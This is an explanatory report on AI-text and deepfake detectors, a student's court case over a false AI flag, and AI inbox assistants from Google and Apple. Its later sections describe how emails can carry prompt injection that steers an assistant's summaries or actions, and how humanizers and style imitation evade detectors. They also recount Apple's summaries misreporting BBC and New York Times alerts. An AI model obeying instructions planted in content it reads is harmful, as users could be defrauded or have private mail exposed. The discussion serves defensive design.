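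*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an exam for non-native speakers of English, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of the essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

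The two sets of essays came from different sources, so this comparison alone doesn't show that vocabulary was the cause. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%, about a fifth of the rate for the students' original wording. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%.

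The detectors were also easy to evade. They caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT revised the essays in "literary language".

The study was small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin, which sells software for checking students' work, later reported that non-native writers had significantly more false positives only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

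### Independent tests of newer detectors

The best detectors are much better now. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four language models write a matching version of each passage. With the threshold in the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero missed a similar share but flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai rarely flagged human writing but missed 37% of the passages by one model, Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa, a free detector, flagged 95% of the human passages, which made it useless at that threshold.

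Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Each detector missed 1% or less of the text that language models wrote from short, plain prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

Other researchers have tested Pangram on older human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used scientific abstracts, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from four academic fields. The table shows how much human writing the detectors wrongly flagged.

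| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 | – | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | – | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0 | 0 | – |

Pangram wrongly flagged 3 of nearly 28,000 texts, or about 1 in 9,300. That figure combines several versions of the detector and very different kinds of writing, but it is far lower than any false-positive rate Liang and colleagues found. The rate could still be high for one group even if the average is low, and the people most at risk of a false accusation do not write like the established authors in Epoch AI's test.

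These tests use old writing because only old writing is certain to be human. When Karr and colleagues ran the detectors on abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of these flags were probably correct and others may have been mistakes, but nobody can say how many of each. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or the detector may be less reliable on theology, since scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary.

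### New models, imitation and disguise

A detector trained on text from older language models may fail on the next one. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts. They trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites by its next model, but they caught 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

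Adding the new model to the training data helped, but a single detector trained on all 23 models still missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors and flagging anything that any of them flagged caught nearly everything, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A forger can also ask a model to imitate a particular person's style. When Epoch AI gave language models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. This matters for a gatekeeper because someone impersonating a colleague would want to copy that colleague's style anyway.

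"Humanizers" are programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors, and the evidence on them conflicts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages reworded by a humanizer called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed around half or more. A year later, Karr and colleagues found that both detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts reworded by a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. They did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning, which would matter to a forger. Still, a detector's success against one humanizer is clearly weak evidence that it will work against another.

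A forger can also run text through a detector. Jabarian and Imas paid about 0.16 cents to screen a short passage with Pangram, so a thousand test messages of the kind Lowd and Meek described would cost about $1.60.

### Faked images, voices and video

In these tests, the researchers produced the AI writing themselves, which gave the text detectors an advantage. Detectors of faked media do much worse on material that people outside the research have made and shared.

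For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Most of it came from people who had asked TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, whether it was fake. The researchers measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives .5. Nine free detectors had AUCs between .87 and 1.00 on the data their developers had originally used to test them, but between .43 and .63 on the new collection.

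Commercial detectors did better. The table shows the best one for each medium.

| Medium | Items classified correctly | Fakes caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 99% |

People tend to submit things they can't judge for themselves, so this collection was harder than what they see on an ordinary day. But it is probably close to what people would most want a gatekeeper to check. The shares in the last column would be lower where fakes are rarer.

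Many of the failures had ordinary causes. When fake audio had background music, which forgers often add, the share that detectors missed rose by 26 percentage points. Video detectors also did worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake. Retraining the free detectors on part of the new collection brought the best of them to 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, close to the accuracy of the commercial products. This suggests that recent training examples matter more than any secret method.

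In July 2026, detectors still did worse in the real world than in the laboratory, according to the tests reviewed in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). On one set of AI images chosen because they fool people, the leading detectors did little better than guessing. In another test, changing the quality of the files defeated most of the free detectors.

### A zero for a history essay

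Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, spent more than a year contesting one detector's verdict. The judge in the case, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, sets out what happened:

1. On 7 November 2024, Newby submitted an essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. Ten days later his professor gave it a zero.
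2. On 20 November, the professor formally accused him of using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied it and submitted results from two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.
3. On 3 December, the university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.
4. The next day, the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. Instead, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student objected again. The professor encouraged him to do so.
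5. Newby appealed. On 7 December the same officer turned him down, saying that faculty members had reviewed the evidence.
6. Newby sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

Adelphi's rules required the university to show that misconduct was more likely than not. In practice, Newby had to prove he had written his own essay. A second finding against him could have led to expulsion. His family told Newsday that the case had cost them a six-figure sum. Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his grading experience.

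In court, Newby had to show that the university had acted without a rational basis or broken its own rules. Marber found that it had done both. The professor's message undermined the accusation, Newby had no adviser of his choice, and the university had ignored his evidence. The officer who had found against Newby had also decided his appeal.

The judge did not decide who wrote the essay. Adelphi should have considered the other two detectors' results, but they didn't prove much either. The three detectors had given opposite answers about the same text, and none could show why. A plagiarism checker can produce the source a student copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that an AI detector has no such evidence.

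In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reports on other writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged their work as AI-written and who don't know what triggered the result.

### Errors that nobody can correct

After 14 months and a lawsuit, nobody had established whether the text was AI-written, so Turnitin had no answer it could use to correct its detector. An email recipient can give a spam filter this kind of answer by clicking to mark a message as spam or not spam.

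Developers of AI detectors can have any new model write as many training examples as they like, but they lack a way to find out which verdicts were wrong once people are using the detector. Newby could report a false positive, but a student who had cheated could make much the same report, and nobody reports a fake they believe is real.

Even specialists can't always tell whether media is fake. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a team of seven searched for each item's original source and checked the item for signs of manipulation. When they couldn't decide, they labelled the item "unknown" and left it out of the test. That is sensible in research, but a gatekeeper would still have to handle such items somehow.

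Some audio labels depended on detectors. When the team couldn't trace a recording, they labeled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made audio detectors look better than they were. A gatekeeper trained on other gatekeepers' verdicts would have the same fault, with no outside check to reveal it.

### Made with AI, but not false

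Even a perfect detector of AI use would not detect whether media is misleading, which is what most users care about. Chandra and colleagues counted media as fake if someone had used AI to generate or manipulate it. By that definition, a skilled impersonator's imitation of a president is real audio. A video of a speech dubbed by a human actor is also real, but it becomes fake if AI adjusts the speaker's lips to fit an accurate translation.

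A gatekeeper that warned about AI writing would flag an honest invoice that a supplier wrote with AI and miss a false one that a fraudster typed by hand.

AI writing becomes weaker evidence of fraud as more honest people use AI. In 2025, the detector Pangram flagged at least half the text as AI-written in 5.6% of a sample of submissions to one section of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2026 the share was 43.7%, according to the conference's own analysis (NeurIPS, 2026). Suppose 90% of fraudulent messages involve AI. If 10% of genuine messages do too, knowing that a message involves AI multiplies the odds that it is fraudulent by 9, but if 60% do, it multiplies them by only 1.5.

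Much AI-written text is also partly written by people, so a yes-or-no verdict can't describe it accurately. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, had language models lightly polish 400 articles written by people. The best commercial detector was 92% accurate on ordinary articles but 12% accurate on those polished by two of the models.

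Pangram's results for English text vary with how heavily a model has edited it. The NeurIPS organisers had a model proofread and lightly edit ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. Karr and colleagues asked for a fuller rewrite to improve the prose, and Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of the results. Their paper treats these rewrites as a stand-in for permitted editing, which is too generous, since many teachers would object to a complete rewording. But the ideas and findings were still the human author's, and Pangram measured only the wording.

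Some detectors now offer a "mixed" verdict, which helps to describe writing that is part human and part AI but brings more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use made the false-positive rate about ten times higher. *MixDetect* (2026) proposes marking the words that AI has changed instead of giving the whole text one label. That would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show whether the text was true.

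### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend, according to a Brennan Center essay.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They proposed that a false claim of misinformation could work by making people unsure what was true or by rallying a politician's supporters against opponents. Politicians caught in a scandal kept more support by calling the story fake than by apologising or saying nothing. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the tactic worked on voters of different parties but was less effective against video. In another of the experiments,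 a fact-check could eliminate the benefit.

The exception for video may not last, because people have had much better reasons to doubt what they see since the paper first appeared in February 2024. The experiments also measured survey answers, which may differ from how people would vote after weeks of news coverage.

Detectors could reduce the dividend by confirming that a recording is real, but their mistakes could also increase it. A politician can run a genuine recording through several detectors and publish only a result that calls it fake. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of real recordings, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag a given real recording 41% of the time. A gatekeeper should therefore show its user every result, including those from detectors that found nothing wrong.

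### The case for using detectors anyway

Defenders of detectors argue that doing nothing also harms people. Fake reviews mislead customers, and editors and peer reviewers spend hours on papers whose authors may not have checked them. No human staff could read everything closely enough to catch these reviews and papers.

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text. They also tested a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Because they expect detectors' performance to change, they recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

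The other part of the defence is that nobody should rely on a detector alone. Turnitin told Newsday that its product was meant to be "one, but not the only, tool". ICLR, another AI conference, asked people to look for further evidence, such as made-up claims, when they suspected that AI had written a review, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

This works only if the other evidence is independent of the detector. Newby's professor had Turnitin's score and his own impression that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. Both were based on the style of the same essay, so anything unusual about how Newby wrote, or how his tutor helped him, could have affected them both. Counting them as two separate signs of AI would repeat the naive Bayes filter's mistake with "sex" and "sexy".

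The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, took more care. They included Seth Lazar, who had earlier proposed the "attention guardians". The track's rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram's usual settings, which assess 250 to 350 words at a time, flagged at least 90% of the text in 42.7% of about 970 submissions. The organisers switched to passages of about 100 words, which made the detector less likely to flag a whole page because of a few sentences, and the share fell to 12.7%. They also considered what authors had declared about their AI use and whether any author had submitted several papers alone.

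They rejected 178 papers with no ordinary right of appeal. For another 123, the authors could appeal by supplying earlier versions to show that the paper's substance came before the AI's edits. A version history is much better evidence than a second detector's result because it doesn't depend on the style of the finished text, but only authors who kept one can use it.

Under the NeurIPS rules, a paper with 80% to 90% of its text flagged normally got a chance to appeal. But if the authors had said they used no AI, or hadn't declared any use, NeurIPS rejected the paper without appeal if at least 50% was flagged. This treats a denial as a lie, which is reasonable only if the detector is right. The detector was probably right in nearly all of the 22 cases, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference had reached 50%. But if it was wrong about any of them, authors who had truthfully denied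 using AI lost the right to appeal because of that denial.

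## AI assistants that sort and summarise the inbox

Few people run a detector on their email, but the large mailbox providers now have AI assistants that pick out important messages from the mail the spam filter lets through, summarise them and draft replies. These assistants mainly judge importance, not authenticity. But if one summarises an emailed invoice as "Pay Harbour Paper by Friday", it presents the invoice as real, and the user may never look at the sender's address.

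### What the products do

Google announced most of Gmail's AI features in January 2026. When someone opens a long conversation, Gemini, Google's AI model, summarises the key points for free. The summaries launched in English in the United States, and by May Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* listed eight languages. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* explains that paying subscribers can also ask questions about their mail, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year.

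AI Inbox is a separate view in Gmail with two lists. One contains suggested to-dos, with the required action in bold, such as the date a bill is due. The other summarises topics whose details are spread across several conversations. According to Google's June 2026 help page, *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, the view draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, which excludes promotions and social notifications. It also leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it doesn't support attachments or encrypted mail. Each item links to the email or other source behind it.

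At first, only testers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan had AI Inbox. In May 2026, Google began offering it on cheaper plans in the United States and added draft replies (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). In October, it started to reach paying customers of Workspace, Google's office software for organisations (Releasebot, 2026, *Gmail Updates & Release Notes*), but it was still limited to English speakers in the United States (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). The newest addition, reported on 4 December, groups newsletters and promotions into bundles that Workspace users can archive with one click (Touil, 2026, *Gmail AI Inbox Bundles Newsletters for One-Click Archiving*).

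Apple Mail shows a short summary of each unread email in place of the message's first lines. Its Priority Messages feature moves time-sensitive mail to the top of the inbox. Apple's examples are a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass. iPhones and iPads can also summarise notifications from other apps.

Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), a guide for senders, compared the providers' help pages in late September. It found that Yahoo had message summaries and that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, summarised Outlook conversations on request.

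| Product | What the AI does | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail conversation summaries | Condenses a long conversation | Opening the conversation |
| Gmail AI Inbox | Lists to-dos and topics, drafts replies | Opening the AI Inbox view |
| Apple Mail summaries | Replaces the preview of each unread email | Automatic once Apple Intelligence is on |
| Apple Mail Priority Messages | Moves time-sensitive mail to the top | Automatic, with an off switch |
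| Yahoo Mail | Summarises messages | A setting |
| Outlook | Summarises a conversation | The user's request |

Apple Mail shows summaries in the inbox that users haven't requested, so they read text that the sender didn't write, whereas Outlook users ask for a summary and know that they are reading one.

### On unless someone turns it off

On 10 November 2026, Google began switching on conversation summaries and a drafting tool, "Help me write", for all Workspace users aged 18 and over (Google, 2026). Some organisations already had them. The rollout was to take up to 15 days, and users and administrators could turn the features off.

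The default applies only to accounts that have Gmail's "smart features" enabled. According to *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026), these features start switched on except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. People in these places therefore have to opt in to get the summaries, while most others get them unless they opt out.

Alamo found no setting in Google's instructions that turns off only the summaries. Users have to turn off smart features, which also removes suggested text and the sorting of mail into tabs. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, had complained in June that anyone who wanted Gemini's help with spreadsheets also had to let it read their email. The complaint is fair for most users, though a few Workspace plans let administrators turn off Gemini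 in Gmail alone. Users can turn off AI Inbox separately by clearing its checkbox, but Google's October notes list no administrator control for it.

An employer can also set a default for smart features, but employees can override it. Alamo suggests deciding inbox by inbox, since a front desk that answers questions about opening hours has less to lose than a bookkeeper who receives notices from the bank. That is sensible advice for the organisation, but it doesn't help the people who write to it, because they can't tell whether a recipient will read their email or a summary of it.

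### When the user reads the summary instead

Spam filters make one decision about each message and leave its text alone. Assistants can go wrong in more ways:

| What the software does | Possible error | What the user sees | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Puts a real invoice in the spam folder | Nothing | Open the spam folder |
| Ranks | Leaves the invoice off the to-do list | A list that looks complete | Read the ordinary inbox |
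| Rewrites | Gets the amount or the meaning wrong | A clear sentence under the supplier's name | Open the email |
| Acts | Archives or answers the wrong email | Possibly nothing | Check a record of its actions |

The original email usually survives all four errors, but the user may have no reason to look for it. Someone who has read a summary feels that they know what the email says, whereas a person browsing a spam folder knows that they haven't read the messages in it.

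The "Mark all as read" button in Gmail's AI Inbox clears a topic's updates from the summary view and also marks the underlying emails as read in the ordinary inbox. Gmail then displays the emails as if the user had opened them, even though the user has read only a few sentences by Gemini. A better design would keep a separate mark for messages that the user has seen only in summary.

Errors also add up when one filter works on the output of another. To appear in AI Inbox, an email must get past the spam filter, land in the Primary tab and then seem important enough to list. If each step kept 98% of important mail, and their errors were independent, only about 94% would reach the list. The user would miss about three times as much important mail as with the spam filter alone.

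A reviewer for Android Authority (2026) wrote that AI Inbox was useful early on because of "everything it removed", but the reviewer could only check what it had left out by going back to the crowded inbox it was supposed to replace. Bundles also risk hiding wanted mail. If a bundle includes a wanted message by mistake, a single click archives that message with the rest, and AI Inbox is unlikely to show it again because it leaves out archived mail.

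Summaries make forged emails harder to recognise. Suppose a forger sends an invoice from the lookalike domain harbour-paper.example, and it reaches the Primary tab. The clues are the hyphen in the sender's address and the unfamiliar account number in the attached PDF. A to-do that reads "Pay Harbour Paper by Friday" leaves out the address, and an assistant that doesn't read attachments can't detect the unfamiliar account number. The user sees the forged bill in the same type and tone as a real dentist appointment.

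Google's release notes suggest using Gmail's search to ask which of a supplier's invoices the user has paid and which are outstanding. A forged invoice looks like an outstanding one. Unless the assistant checks it against the user's orders and the bank details on file, the assistant may include the forgery in a list of real debts, where it will look more convincing than it did as a single email.

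Links to source emails give users a partial check on an assistant's answers. Gmail Live, a voice feature that answers questions about the user's mail, shows a card with the source email at every turn of the conversation, so a careful user can quickly catch a misreading. The card shows that the email exists, but not that it is genuine, so a forged invoice could still deceive the user.

### Apple's false headlines

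In December 2024, Apple launched its AI features in the UK, including one that groups an iPhone's notifications and summarises them in a sentence. Within days, one of these summaries made BBC News appear to report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC complained to Apple.

Willison (2024), in *14th December 2024*, passed on another such error, found by Ken Schwencke, in which a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued the warrant, but nobody had arrested him. A headline is already about as short as it can be without changing its meaning, so a program that shortens it further easily drops a word its meaning depends on.

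The recipient's own software introduced these errors after the BBC's genuine alerts had reached the phone, and displayed them under the BBC's name. They were therefore neither false positives nor false negatives. Checking a message's origin can't protect a reader from an assistant that misreports it, since a signature on the BBC's alerts would have been valid. A sender's good reputation makes the error worse, because readers believe what appears under a name they trust, such as the BBC's.

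The BBC was also poorly placed to catch mistakes. As Willison understood it, a small language model on the phone wrote the summaries, so the BBC would not have seen them. It depended on readers to notice when an alert didn't match the story.

Apple's response came in stages:

1. The BBC complained in December but got no reply until January.
2. Apple then promised a software update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this did not go far enough, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* recounts.
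3. Later in January, Apple disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next iPhone software, iOS 18.3.
4. For other apps, the same version put summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

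Only a small group of users and developers had the test version. AP noted that such changes usually reach everyone several weeks later. Until then, most owners who wanted to avoid false headlines had to switch off the summaries themselves.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called the feature a blow to the credibility of the media and a danger to the public's right to reliable information, according to Silicon Republic. Labels would not have answered that objection, because italics mark every AI summary and so don't help readers tell which ones are wrong. A reader who took the warning seriously would have to open every story, so the summaries would save no time.

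Disabling the feature for news dealt with the problem. Apple could do this because news apps are easy to identify, and it had a strong reason to act because a famous broadcaster was complaining in public. But Apple Mail still summarises every unread email once a user turns on Apple Intelligence. If it shortened "I can't approve the payment until Tom signs" to "Approves the payment", the sender would not know, and the recipient would find out only by opening the email or after paying.

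Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. A newspaper could have an editor approve one summary for all its readers. With private email, only the recipient could check the summary, but they would have to read the email, which the summary is meant to spare them.

Shortening a ten-word message to eight words saves the reader little time, so a cautious assistant would quote short messages in full. When summarising longer ones, it would copy amounts, dates, names and words such as "not" and "unless" exactly. Ordinary software could check that every figure in the summary also appears in the email. This would catch an invented amount but not "Netanyahu arrested", which was false even though each word fairly matched something in the alert.

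### Urgent mail and scams

An assistant that ranks mail can also do harm without changing the text of any message, by moving a scam to the top of the inbox. Apple's priority feature looks for time-sensitive messages, and Google wants items such as "a bill due tomorrow" at the top of AI Inbox. Fraudsters have long tried to sound urgent, because people in a hurry are less likely to check.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the messages that reach an inbox is a phishing email. Half of the phishing emails sound urgent, and so do 5% of the genuine messages. If an assistant moves every message that sounds urgent to the top of the inbox, about 1 in 100 of the messages it moves will be phishing, ten times the share in the inbox as a whole. Even if the spam filter worked well, the assistant will have moved half of the few scams it missed to the top.

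It is unclear how often this happens in practice. iPhone Life's *How to Get Rid of Mailbox Priority in Mail App on iPhone* mentions complaints that Apple's feature, which arrived with iOS 18.2, doesn't work as promised, but these are too vague to show that it promotes scams. The arithmetic is a reason to expect the problem in any system that relies mainly on urgency. A well-designed system would also use other evidence.

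Google's AI Inbox also uses three signals to identify the people who matter to a user: whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts, and what relationships Gemini can infer from the content of messages. The first two are hard for a stranger to fake because they mostly depend on what the user has done. The third may be easier to fake, since senders write much of that content and anyone can begin an email "Following up on our call last week". The user's own replies should count for more than a stranger's claims, but Google doesn't explain in its launch post whether they do, or how much weight this third signal gets.

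Preferring known senders doesn't protect against a thief who has broken into a supplier's account, and it ranks honest strangers lower, such as the man in Egypt whose message Graham's filter blocked. For requests involving money, an assistant could treat urgency as a reason to check the message instead of a reason to promote it. If an urgent invoice came from a domain the user had never received email from, the assistant would note that beside the invoice and not add a "Pay" reminder.

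### Messages written for the assistant

Senders are already adapting to AI summaries. Digital Matters found that no provider documents a way for senders to shape these summaries. It advised senders to put the whole message in the first two lines and make a single request, which also helps human readers. But any text the assistant reads can influence what it writes, so a dishonest sender could also add text meant to manipulate the summary.

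Such a sender can try prompt injection, which exploits the way an assistant built on an LLM handles mail:

1. The provider's software puts together an input for the model. It contains the provider's instructions, the user's request and the text of one or more emails.
2. The model receives all of this as text through the same channel.
3. Training has taught the model to obey the provider and the user, and to treat emails as material to read. But this is a learned habit, not a barrier built into the software.
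4. If text in an email resembles an instruction closely enough, the model may follow it.

A message can therefore try to steer its own judge, whereas a good-word attack can change only a score:

| | Good-word attack on a spam filter | Prompt injection against an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender influences | The score of one message | Anything the assistant writes or does |
| Worst direct result | One unwanted message in the inbox | Depends on the assistant's powers, up to sending out private mail |
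| Effect on other messages | None, unless the filter trains on it | Possible, if the assistant reads them together |
| What the user notices | An advert with odd words in it | Perhaps only a normal-looking summary |

One email's effect on other messages matters for features that combine several emails into one topic. If the assistant reads a supplier's real email together with a forged one, the forged email could contain text meant to change how the assistant describes the supplier.

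A sender can also use the attacks one after the other. AI Inbox ignores spam and everything outside the Primary tab, which keeps most bulk mail away from the model. To reach the assistant, a sender must first get past the ordinary filter, and adding innocent words might help with that. The filter therefore still helps protect the assistant, and mail it blocks should not go to the assistant to be checked again unless the assistant cannot act on it.

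Training the model to ignore instructions from outside helps but is not enough. The memory attack that Antipov reported worked about half the time on a model with such training, though other attacks may succeed more or less often. Willison wrote about the danger to personal assistants in November 2023, and in March 2025 he had seen nothing since then to make it "any less of an open problem".

Even a large improvement would leave a determined attacker with good odds. If a defence reduced the success rate to 1% and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 70 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. Real attempts are not independent, because a message that has failed once will probably fail again, and a wording that works against one user may work against everyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

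Stopping 99% of attempts is good enough for a spam filter but much less reassuring for an assistant that can send email, because one successful attack might expose the contents of a mailbox. The safest designs therefore limit what a successful attack can achieve. An assistant that can only summarise can't forward anything, though it may still mislead its user. Ordinary software outside the model's control can display the sender's full address and the authentication result next to each summary, so that the email's text can't change them.

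### Drafting replies and taking action

Drafting replies is a step between summarising mail and acting on it. AI Inbox prepares a reply that the user can review and send "in seconds", in Kim's words. Since May 2026, "Help me write" can also add relevant information from the user's Google Drive and earlier emails to a draft. This saves work when a colleague asks for a project update. But if a fraudster poses as that colleague, the draft could contain the details the fraudster wanted, and the user could send them with one click. Alamo recommends that a person read every word of an AI draft before it goes out. That person should also check who will receive it, since an accurate reply can still go to the wrong person.

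In May 2026, Google also introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock and takes actions for its user. People choose whether to turn it on, and Google says it is designed to ask before "high-stakes actions", such as sending emails or adding events to a calendar.

Whether an AI assistant needs the user's approval should depend on the message as well as the type of action. An assistant should ask before sending mail. Archiving a message is among the safest things an email program does, because the user can undo it, but archiving an unread court order or a supplier's warning that its account has been hacked could do as much harm as sending the wrong email.

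The approval request also has to be independent of the assistant's description of what it is about to do. If an email has misled the assistant, that description may be false too, and the user could then approve a payment "to Harbour Paper" without seeing the new account number. Ordinary software should take the recipient's address, the amount and the account number directly from the pending action, and show whether the user has dealt with that recipient or account before.

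## When relying on a filter leaves its user worse off

Source links and approval requests protect only a user who reads them, and a user with a good filter has less reason to do so. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, AAAI 2024) models this problem using game theory and shows two ways a filter can fail its user even though its software works as advertised.

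### A game between an operator and a busy reader

The game has two players, a reader and the operator of the reader's filter:

1. A batch of items arrives. Both players know what share of them is fake.
2. The filter's software marks each item as probably genuine or probably fake. Both players know its error rates.
3. The operator blocks items or passes them on, and may use the software's marks to decide.
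4. The reader decides how closely to check what arrives, then accepts or ignores each item.

The players choose their policies at the same time, so the reader can't see the operator's policy before settling on a level of checking. In the simplest version, every gain or loss is one point:

| | Genuine item | Fake item |
|---|---|---|
| The reader accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The operator blocks it or the reader ignores it | −1 | 0 |

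Checking takes the reader's time and attention. Ball and colleagues measure uncertainty about an item by its entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is fake. Each check lowers the reader's payoff by λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty. If λ is .75, completely settling a 50–50 doubt takes away about half a point, so the reader will often prefer a quick, partial check.

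Two cutoffs follow from these payoffs:

upper cutoff = (e^(1/λ) − e^(−1/λ)) / (e^(1/λ) − e^(−2/λ))

lower cutoff = upper cutoff × e^(−1/λ)

With λ at .75, the reader does best to accept everything unchecked if no more than about 25% of what arrives is fake, and to ignore everything if more than about 95% is. Checking is worthwhile only when the share of fakes is between those two levels.

### How a filter becomes useless

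Ball and colleagues think that when companies compete on detection benchmarks, the operator may care about what the reader accepts but not about the effort of checking.

Suppose 960 of 1,000 items are fake, and software catches 70% of the fakes but also flags 30% of the genuine items. If the operator blocks everything flagged, 288 fakes and 28 genuine items get through. About 91% of what arrives is fake, so checking is worthwhile. With the best check given the effort involved, the reader accepts about 44% of the genuine items and 1.4% of the fakes.

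But the operator could now do slightly better by passing on the flagged items too and leaving the reader to sort them out. With the same checking, the reader would accept about 5.3 more genuine items. Each would turn a loss of one point into a gain of one, adding 10.6 points to the operator's score. The reader would also accept about 9.6 more fakes, which would take away 9.6 points. The operator would gain one point overall, and the extra checking would not count against its score.

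The reader can foresee this. If the operator passes everything on, 96% of what arrives is fake, so the reader ignores it all and loses all 40 genuine items, just as if there were no filter. Both players would do better if the operator could make a binding promise to block flagged items. The reader would lose about 37 points instead of 40, and the operator about 19.

The promise isn't needed if the software is accurate enough. For a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the operator is tempted to pass flagged items on when the ratio *d*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *d*)) is below about 6. In the example it is 5.4. If the software caught 80% of fakes and flagged 20% of genuine items, the ratio would be 16, and the operator would willingly block what it flagged. Good spam filters are far above 6, but some of the free deepfake detectors that did little better than guessing on real-world media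 might not reach it.

### Why a better filter can lower payoffs

In the second version of the game, the operator does count the effort the reader spends checking, but an attacker chooses how many fakes to send and wants the reader to accept as many as possible. Sending fakes is free, and the reader knows how many the attacker sends.

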